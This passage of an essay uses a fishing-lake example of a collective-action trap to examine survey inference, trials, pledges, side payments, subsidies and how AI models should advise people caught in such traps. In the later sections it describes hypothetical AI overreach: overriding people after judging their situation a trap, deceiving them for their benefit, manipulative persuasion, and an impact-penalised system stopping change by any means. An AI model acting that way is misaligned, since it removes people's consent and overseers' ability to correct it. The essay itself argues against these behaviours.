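On the lake, behaviour gives a ratio of 1, because trapped crews and content crews fish in the same way. Suppose an interviewer now asks the ten crews whether they would back a binding limit on all ten boats, and eight say yes. How much this tells us depends on how often crews who were content with heavy fishing would also say yes. Let trapped crews say yes 85% of the time. The table compares two possibilities for content crews:

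| | Content crews say yes 20% of the time | Politeness raises this to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio from each yes | 0.85 ÷ 0.20 = 4.25 | 0.85 ÷ 0.60 = 1.417 |
| Ratio from each no | 0.15 ÷ 0.80 = 0.1875 | 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375 |
| Eight yeses | 4.25⁸ ≈ 106,000 | 1.417⁸ ≈ 16.2 |
| Two noes | 0.1875² ≈ 0.035 | 0.375² ≈ 0.14 |
| Odds for a trap | About 3,700 to 1 | About 2.3 to 1 |
| Probability of a trap, starting from 50% | 99.97% | 70% |

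The same ten answers are close to proof in one column but weak evidence in the other. An observer should therefore spend at least as much effort learning how people who are content answer as collecting more answers.

Multiplying the ratios also requires the answers to be independent, meaning that once we know whether the crews are trapped, one crew's answer doesn't help us predict the next crew's. A shared bias, such as politeness, breaks this assumption. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that politeness is influencing the answers. A content crew then has a 24% chance of saying yes. If one content crew says yes, the chance that politeness is influencing the answers rises to 25%, and the next content crew's chance of saying yes rises to 30%.

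If the observer used the 24% and multiplied as though the ten answers were independent, it would get odds of about 960 to 1 for a trap. The correct method is to calculate how likely all ten answers are with politeness and without it, and then average the two, which gives odds of about 23 to 1.

Interviewing more crews may not help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that politeness makes content crews say yes as often as trapped ones. Any set of answers is then at least a tenth as likely to come from content crews as from trapped ones, so the answers can't favor "trapped" over "content" by more than 10 to 1, however many crews the observer interviews. The observer would do better to look for evidence that politeness doesn't affect, such as a secret ballot or the crews' willingness to pay for patrols.

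The calculation has also left out the possibility that the lake is contested. Suppose the observer starts out thinking it equally likely that all ten crews are trapped, that all ten are content, and that eight are trapped while the two deep-water crews are content. After eight yeses and two noes, the probabilities are:

| | Without politeness | With politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped | 47% | 39% |
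| Contested | 53% | 44% |
| Endorsed | 0.01% | 17% |

A survey that gave odds of 3,700 to 1 against contentment doesn't distinguish a trap from a contested state, because the two noes could come from trapped crews who distrust the proposal or from crews who would lose from it. The observer can often find out which by recording who gave each answer instead of only the total. If both noes came from the deep-water crews, and no one answered out of politeness, they would favour "contested" over "trapped" by about 28 to 1.

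The observer should report all three probabilities, the alternative it asked about, and what it assumed about politeness. Giving a single verdict would hide the disagreement that matters most to the two crews who might lose.

### When a trial is worth more than another survey

Leaving patrols aside, each crew gains 6 a season from a limit on the original lake if the crews are trapped, and loses 3 if they are content. If those were the only possibilities, the limit would be worth imposing on average whenever the probability of a trap was above one third, so an observer who was 70% sure of a trap would not need more evidence. If the lake is contested, though, two crews lose so that the others can gain, and the average doesn't show this.

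Some mistakes are harder to undo than others. Crews who sell their heavy gear because of an unnecessary limit may not be able to buy it back. If the observer misses a trap, the fish may run out before anyone corrects the mistake.

A trial can reduce the harm from a wrong judgment. Suppose the decision covers ten seasons, and the observer is 70% sure that the crews are trapped and 30% sure that they are content. A permanent limit is worth an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 3 = 3.3 per crew each season, or 33 in all. Now suppose the crews try the limit for one season, learn whether they prefer light fishing, and keep the limit only if they do. The trial season is still worth 3.3 on average, but because the crews drop the limit if it hurts them, each of the next nine is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, for a total of 41.1. If the observer instead spent the first season on more interviews with the same bias,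 the crews would forgo the 3.3 and the observer would be about as unsure as before.

These figures apply only if one season is long enough to learn the answer. If fish stocks take several years to recover, a short trial will show the crews the limit's drawbacks before its benefits, and they may reject a rule they would have liked. A trial is also less useful if people behave differently because they know it will end.

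Chignik's co-op worked partly as a trial, since members chose each year whether to join. The rise from 77 members to 87 suggests that people liked it, although some may have joined to help it reach 85 members, the threshold for a larger allotment per member. But the co-op also changed the independents' share of the fish without their agreement. A fairer trial would have used the co-op's gains to guarantee the independents their previous earnings while the trial lasted.

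Trials are most useful when interviews share a bias that the observer can't remove and people can easily go back afterwards. Either the present state or the alternative could be the harder one to reverse. If the fish are close to running out, continuing to fish heavily may be irreversible, and a temporary limit is the more cautious choice.

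## What an assistant should do in a trapped equilibrium

Suppose an AI assistant has worked through those questions and is fairly sure that the ten crews are trapped. One of the fishers asks it how to fish next season. If it recommends light fishing because all ten would choose that together, its user earns 1 instead of 4, and the other nine crews, who didn't ask, gain 1 each. If it recommends heavy fishing, its user earns 4. But if every crew has an assistant that gives this advice, the lake stays as it is.

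### Advising one fisher or all ten

The assistant can keep the two questions separate. It can tell the fisher that heavy fishing pays 3 more whatever the others do and that all ten crews would earn 10 if they all fished lightly, and it can offer to help draft a proposal to the other crews. The fisher may still choose to fish lightly alone, but if the assistant made that choice without telling the fisher, it would in effect be working for the other nine crews.

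Assistants that consider only their own user's payoff can make a trap worse. AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, have knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small language models write strategies for repeated social dilemmas, instructing them to favour either themselves or the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever set-up earned more. In larger groups the selfish strategies took over, and total earnings ended up low.

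The pay-offs in one of their games suggest why group size matters. A contributor gives up 1, which the game doubles and divides equally among the group. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so a player gains much more from selfish instructions in the larger group. Yet each player earns 2 a round if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. The simulated players were anonymous and couldn't talk, which makes cooperation harder than it would be for ten crews who know each other.

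An assistant can also harm people who have no dealings with its user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helped one person in a small grid world with a bystander present. The help reduced the bystander's ability to act in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending largely on the assistant's objective and capabilities.

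An assistant that advises five or more of the crews could also make all of its users better off by recommending light fishing to them all, even if the other crews kept fishing heavily. When k crews fish lightly and the rest fish heavily, each light crew earns k. Four crews fishing lightly would earn the same 4 each that they earn now, but five would earn 5 each. Each user could still gain 3 by ignoring the advice, and an honest assistant would have to say so if asked.

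Joint advice like this can harm people outside the group that receives it. Competition is a social dilemma for landlords, who would all earn more if they all charged more. An assistant that advised most of the landlords in a town could help them raise rents together, at their tenants' expense. An assistant therefore has to consider how coordinating its users would affect everyone else before it does so.

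Even an assistant meant for a group can leave people out. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research in which group itineraries omitted some travellers' preferences and scheduling agents committed to plans before checking that everyone could attend. An assistant on the lake could easily miss the two deep-water crews in the same way.

### Leaving things as they are

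A cautious designer might prefer an assistant that changes as little as possible. The designer could add an impact penalty, which lowers the assistant's reward by an amount that grows with how much it changes the world.

Without a penalty, a limit on all ten boats is worth imposing on average if the probability of a trap is above one third, because each crew gains 6 if they are trapped and loses 3 if they are content. A penalty of q per crew raises that threshold to (3 + q)/9. A moderate penalty of 3 doubles it to two thirds, which has the same effect as demanding stronger evidence and is sensible when the evidence is poor. With a penalty of 6, the system never acts, even if it is certain that the crews are trapped.

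The penalty's effect also depends on what the designer compares the world with. Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and will hold 50 in five years if nobody steps in. A penalty for any departure from today's lake gives the system a reason to stop the fishing by whatever means it has, much as the robot in the tests by Shah and colleagues broke the toy train to stop it moving. If the penalty is instead for any departure from what would have happened without the system, saving 50 tonnes of fish counts as a large impact, so the system lets the fishing continue. Neither penalty depends on what the crews want.

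Penalizing the loss of options fits the problem better. A limit that the crews can lift next year removes few options, while helping them catch the last of the fish removes many. But this penalty still only restrains the system and gives it no reason to help anyone out of a trap.

### Telling people what others want, and persuading them

Telling people what others think helped in Saudi Arabia because a mistaken belief was holding some families back. On the lake, a fisher who learns that the other nine crews want a limit still earns 3 more by fishing heavily. Learning this might encourage the crews to call a meeting, but they would still need to hold one.

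An assistant could go further and try to persuade people to cooperate. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,283 people who played five rounds of a game, usually in groups of five. Each player got 10 tokens a round and could give any number of them to prevent an imaginary flood. If a group of five gave at least 30 tokens, its members kept the rest. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that they all lost everything for that round.

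If all five give 6, each keeps 4. If nobody gives anything, each has a 20% chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2 on average. Both are equilibria, since no player can reach 30 alone. The game is therefore more like the Stag Hunt than the lake, and persuasion should have a better chance of working.

In some groups, each player chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds before deciding how much to contribute. When the assistant argued for cooperation, contributions and success rates rose significantly, and by more than when players only read a fixed message. But the effect faded after the first few rounds, even though the conversations continued. When the assistant argued for selfishness, the damage was larger and lasted much longer, especially when it tailored its arguments to how each player liked to divide money with others.

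These results suggest that persuasion is a weak remedy, and they show that an assistant could push a group into a trap more easily than it could keep a group out of one. It also matters whether an assistant is informing people or trying to persuade them. A fisher persuaded by an assistant to fish lightly still earns 1.

### Pledges that bind only if enough people join

A conditional pledge removes the risk of being the only one to hold back. Each fisher signs a promise to fish lightly, which takes effect only if enough others sign. The threshold involves a trade-off. The last column assumes that each fisher signs with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest:

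| Signatures needed | Each signer earns if exactly that many sign | Each non-signer earns | Chance that the pledge takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | – | 35% |

If the pledge needs all ten signatures, a fisher loses nothing by signing, because the fisher either earns 10 when everyone signs or is released when the pledge lapses. But one person who forgets, objects or wants a bribe can stop it. With a threshold of five, the pledge can survive five refusals, but everybody would rather be one of the five who don't sign, so they may all wait for each other. An assistant could help by collecting signatures privately and announcing them only once there are enough, so that nobody learns who signed a pledge that failed.

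Someone also has to enforce the pledge, because a signer who breaks it gains 3. On the muddy beach, enforcement would matter only until all the crews had moved. If five crews moved to the road beach together, they would earn 7 each at first, less than the 9 they had before. The other five would then gain by following, and all ten would end up with 12 each.

The campus-wide TikTok deactivation was a proposal of this kind, but it never took effect, so it can't show whether such pledges work.

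### Payments between the people involved

Payments can change which choice pays best. Suppose each fisher promises to pay 0.34 to every other fisher who fishes lightly. Anyone who fishes lightly then collects 3.06 from the other nine, slightly more than the 3 from heavy fishing. If all ten fish lightly, the payments cancel out and each earns 10.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, use a similar exchange of promises to make cooperation an equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They also show how such promises can backfire, a problem that the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie identified earlier. Two drivers are heading towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

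| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| First driver goes straight | 2 and 0 | −10 and −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when only the first driver swerves. But suppose the first driver makes a binding promise to pay the second 20 in that case. Swerving alone would then leave the first driver with −19, which is worse than a crash. The second driver can see that the first will now go straight, so the second has to swerve. The seemingly generous promise works as a threat, and the first driver never has to pay the 20. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

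Geffner and colleagues consider two safeguards. In one, the players vote after making their promises, and a single objection cancels them all. In the other, they make promises in small steps, capped so that no single promise changes the game much, and carry on only while everyone agrees. Suppose a change would benefit one player by 10 and harm the other by 3. The first player promises the second 1 in each of six steps, after which the change is worth 4 to the first and 3 to the second. If either tries to grab more on the way, the other stops the process and they stay where they were.

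They prove that, with a few exceptions, such steps can lead from an equilibrium to any outcome that has the highest possible total and leaves everyone better off. They don't prove that the players would get there, and nobody has tested the procedure on a fishery.

The players in that model know each other's payoffs, which real people usually don't. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies two parties who learn what they want as they go, such as a polluting firm and a firm downstream. If the downstream firm can't pay the polluter, and the polluter learns only what is best for itself, the two keep losing about as much in every round as they did at the start. If the downstream firm can pay, it can learn which offers work, and the average loss shrinks towards zero.

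This is a mathematical result for two parties. Scheid and colleagues also cite a study of Danish farmers and waterworks in which bargaining over pollution failed, partly because each side knew things that the other didn't. With ten crews, each would also like the others to pay. Somebody also has to decide who owes whom. If crews have a right to fish heavily, the others must pay them to fish less. If they have no such right, the crews that fish heavily must pay for the damage. Both arrangements can lead to the best total, but they make different people richer.

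### When a subsidy is too large

An outsider such as a government could pay instead. In a coordination game, a small subsidy can have a large effect, because each person knows the others are getting it too and so expects them to join. But Heijmans shows that too large a subsidy can cause a coordination failure.

Take the project from earlier, which leaves each of two people 4 better off if both join (a benefit of 10 for a cost of 6). Now suppose that they could do something else instead, and that nobody knows how much it will be worth when the government sets the subsidy. If the two are slightly unsure about the payoffs, a subsidy of s gets them both to join whenever the alternative is worth less than s − 1:

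| Subsidy to each person | They join if the alternative is worth less than | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | They miss out when it is worth between 0 and 4 |
| 5 | 4 | They join exactly when joining is better |
| 8 | 7 | They join even when it is worth between 4 and 7 |

If the alternative turns out to be worth 6, the subsidy of 8 leads both people to join a project worth 4. Each loses 2, before counting what the subsidy costs taxpayers. The government has moved them from one bad outcome to another, and an observer who saw them both join would probably call the policy a success.

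Heijmans argues that a planner who doesn't yet know which outcome is best should therefore subsidize moderately. He cites research that found policies from the 1930s and 1940s led farmers to rely heavily on pesticides although a better method of pest control already existed. An assistant that is 70% confident it has diagnosed a trap is in a similar position to that planner. It also can't treat a successful subsidy as confirmation of the trap, since the same payment would work on the lake's twin.

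### Helping people decide together

In lab experiments, groups did best when they could talk and make rules that bound everybody. An assistant could help the crews work out the best total catch and divide it. It could also tell each crew what it would lose under a proposed limit, carry offers between crews that distrust each other, and run a secret ballot.

Some researchers want assistants to help with disagreements about values too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, not which side they are on. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one of these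 values to another would become wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

That is a high level of agreement on a divisive subject. But the participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk, and none of them risked losing their livelihood. The two deep-water crews might be less willing to accept a loss of 3 a season.

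### Whose verdict should count

People who disagree about what AI systems should be aligned with would also disagree about what an assistant should do at the lake. The simplest position is that an assistant should serve its user's preferences. If it infers them from behaviour, it will recommend heavy fishing. If it asks, it may learn that the user would like a limit on all ten boats, but it can't deliver one alone. The obvious objection is that if all ten crews have such assistants, they all stay at 4. But few people would trust their affairs to an assistant that sets their interests aside whenever it thinks the group would gain.

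A more ambitious version adds up everyone's preferences and maximizes the total. This would favour ten light boats, by 100 to 40, but only if the system already knew the external terms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises broader objections. There is no agreed way to compare one person's gain with another's, planning for everyone at once is computationally intractable, and a system powerful enough to do it would probably impose its creators' values.

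Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a decision, offers a range of voting rules. Developers already use one, whether or not they mean to. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the standard way of training a model on people's comparisons ranks answers much as a Borda count would. A Borda count gives each option a point for every option a voter ranks below it.

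Under this rule, adding a near-copy of one option can change which option wins. Suppose six crews prefer light fishing and four prefer heavy fishing, so light fishing wins. Now suppose there is a third option, heavy fishing with slightly worse nets, which every crew ranks just below ordinary heavy fishing. Light fishing gets 12 points, two from each of the six crews who put it first. Ordinary heavy fishing gets 14 points, two from each of its four supporters and one from each of the other six crews, so it wins. Halpern and colleagues also describe a proof that a reward model that has to score all answers with one simple formula can rank two answers the wrong way round, even if everyone agrees which is better.

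Better rules can fix the first problem, but they can't make up for a badly chosen question. If a developer asks each fisher which advice is better for that fisher next season, all ten will pick heavy fishing, and every sensible voting rule will select it. It is fair to object that choosing the rule and the question decides much of the result, but current training methods make the same choices implicitly, and people are better off being able to see and contest them.

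Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards negotiated by the people affected. An assistant would promote its user's interests within limits that protect others. If the crews had agreed to fish lightly, every crew's assistant would refuse to help its user cheat. The agreement has to cover all the assistants, because if only one refused to help with heavy fishing, its user would be left with a payoff of 1.

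But people in a trap often haven't agreed on anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that systems could follow the norms people *would* agree to, and that disagreement does little harm where people hardly affect each other. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but hope that people will at least negotiate minimal standards. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea of approximating such agreements with less effort when a full negotiation would take too long.

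Hypothetical agreement is a reasonable guide to small matters, such as whether an assistant should jump a queue for its user. Applying it to the lake raises the original problem again, because the crews there would agree to a limit and those on its twin would not. A system that can't tell the two lakes apart would still have to ask the crews what they would agree to.

Edelman and colleagues want to align institutions along with assistants, because an assistant can serve its user perfectly inside an institution that works against them both. One of their proposals comes closest to fixing the trap itself. An intermediary would bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much customers' lives improve. An intermediary for a whole campus could pay an app to remove the features that make non-users feel left out, a deal no student could negotiate alone.

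It is also the least developed position. The paper describes the approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It depends on separating people's values from mere preferences, such as habits and addictions, and whoever separates them could dismiss a crew's wish to fish heavily as a mere preference. Edelman and colleagues answer that they constrain only the form of values, as a grammar constrains the form of sentences, and leave the content to the people who hold them. An intermediary would still need to measure how well people's lives were going, and companies would have a strong incentive to game the measure.

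Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject preferences as the target altogether. They want AI systems to be competent at solving the user's problem, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They argue that a system aligned with local preferences strengthens a bad equilibrium by fluently justifying it. One of their examples is hiring through personal connections, which about nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said was common where they lived. An assistant that helped each of them use their connections would help keep the practice going.

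On the lake, such an assistant would tell the crews the truth about the fish stock, which many fishers around Uvira might need to hear, and would refuse to help anyone evade a legal closure. But if the lake has no rules, heavy fishing is honest and lawful, and the assistant would recommend it as the competent answer to a fisher who wants to earn more. The fixed limits therefore work against traps that depend on lies or lawbreaking and do little about the others. Where the law itself blocks a way out, as it did for the salmon co-op at Chignik, these limits could even help preserve the trap.

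Kazeev and Phan mainly address a different objection, that their limits are Western values in disguise. They reply that each limit, including accuracy and honesty, can be checked against something other than anyone's preferences, such as whether a claim is true. This reply works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness, because courts and governments decide what the law requires.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an assistant can be honest, serve its user within agreed limits, and help that user propose better limits. The positions differ most over what a system may do when nobody has agreed to anything and the system is confident in its prediction of what people would want.

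### When the system is wrong about the trap

A system that could override people by declaring their world a trap would be dangerous even if it meant well. Almost any behaviour is consistent with people preferring to do something else, so watching them can never prove the system wrong. If they say they are content, the system can attribute that to fear or adaptation. It could then justify any intervention, because no answer they gave would count against it.

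Ordinary mistakes would be common too. Suppose a system examines 1,000 lakes, of which 100 are traps, and its diagnosis is right 90% of the time. It correctly identifies 90 traps, but it also calls 90 of the other 900 lakes traps. If it acted on its own judgement, half its interventions would be mistakes.

Now suppose the assistant can act only where the crews approve a limit by secret ballot, and that they approve one on 90% of the trapped lakes but only 20% of the others. That leaves 81 justified limits and 18 mistaken ones. If each limit expires after a season unless the crews vote to renew it, and they renew 20% of the mistaken ones, about four mistaken limits remain.

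These figures assume that the voters' mistakes are independent of the system's. They wouldn't be if the system had spent the previous month persuading everyone, and the experiment by Møller and colleagues suggests that an assistant can shift people's choices in either direction. The system that proposes a change should therefore not be the crews' only source of information about it. It also should not count the votes or decide which ones to discount.

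Deceiving people for their own good would also spoil their consent. Kazeev and Phan warn that a system trained to produce good outcomes will learn that lies sometimes help, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the system may do, whatever the benefit. On the lake, that rules out falsely telling each crew that the other nine have signed.

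The value of consent also depends on who is asked. A vote among the six crews who drove the other four off the lake would be unanimous. If a majority outvotes the deep-water crews, the system has to report that those crews lost, and preferably help arrange compensation, instead of describing the result as what the fishers wanted.

Waiting for consent can do harm if the fish are about to run out. The assistant can warn the crews and the fishery officers. A public authority may be entitled to impose a short closure before anyone has voted, but the assistant isn't entitled to do so just because it is confident in its diagnosis.

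An expiry date is a better safeguard for the fishing limit on the lake than for a move to the road beach. When the fishing limit lapses, each crew gains by going back to heavy fishing, so the limit survives only if the crews vote for it again. Crews who had moved to the road beach under a temporary pledge would stay after it expired whether they liked it or not, because any crew that left alone would be worse off. Somebody would have to ask them whether they all wanted to go back.
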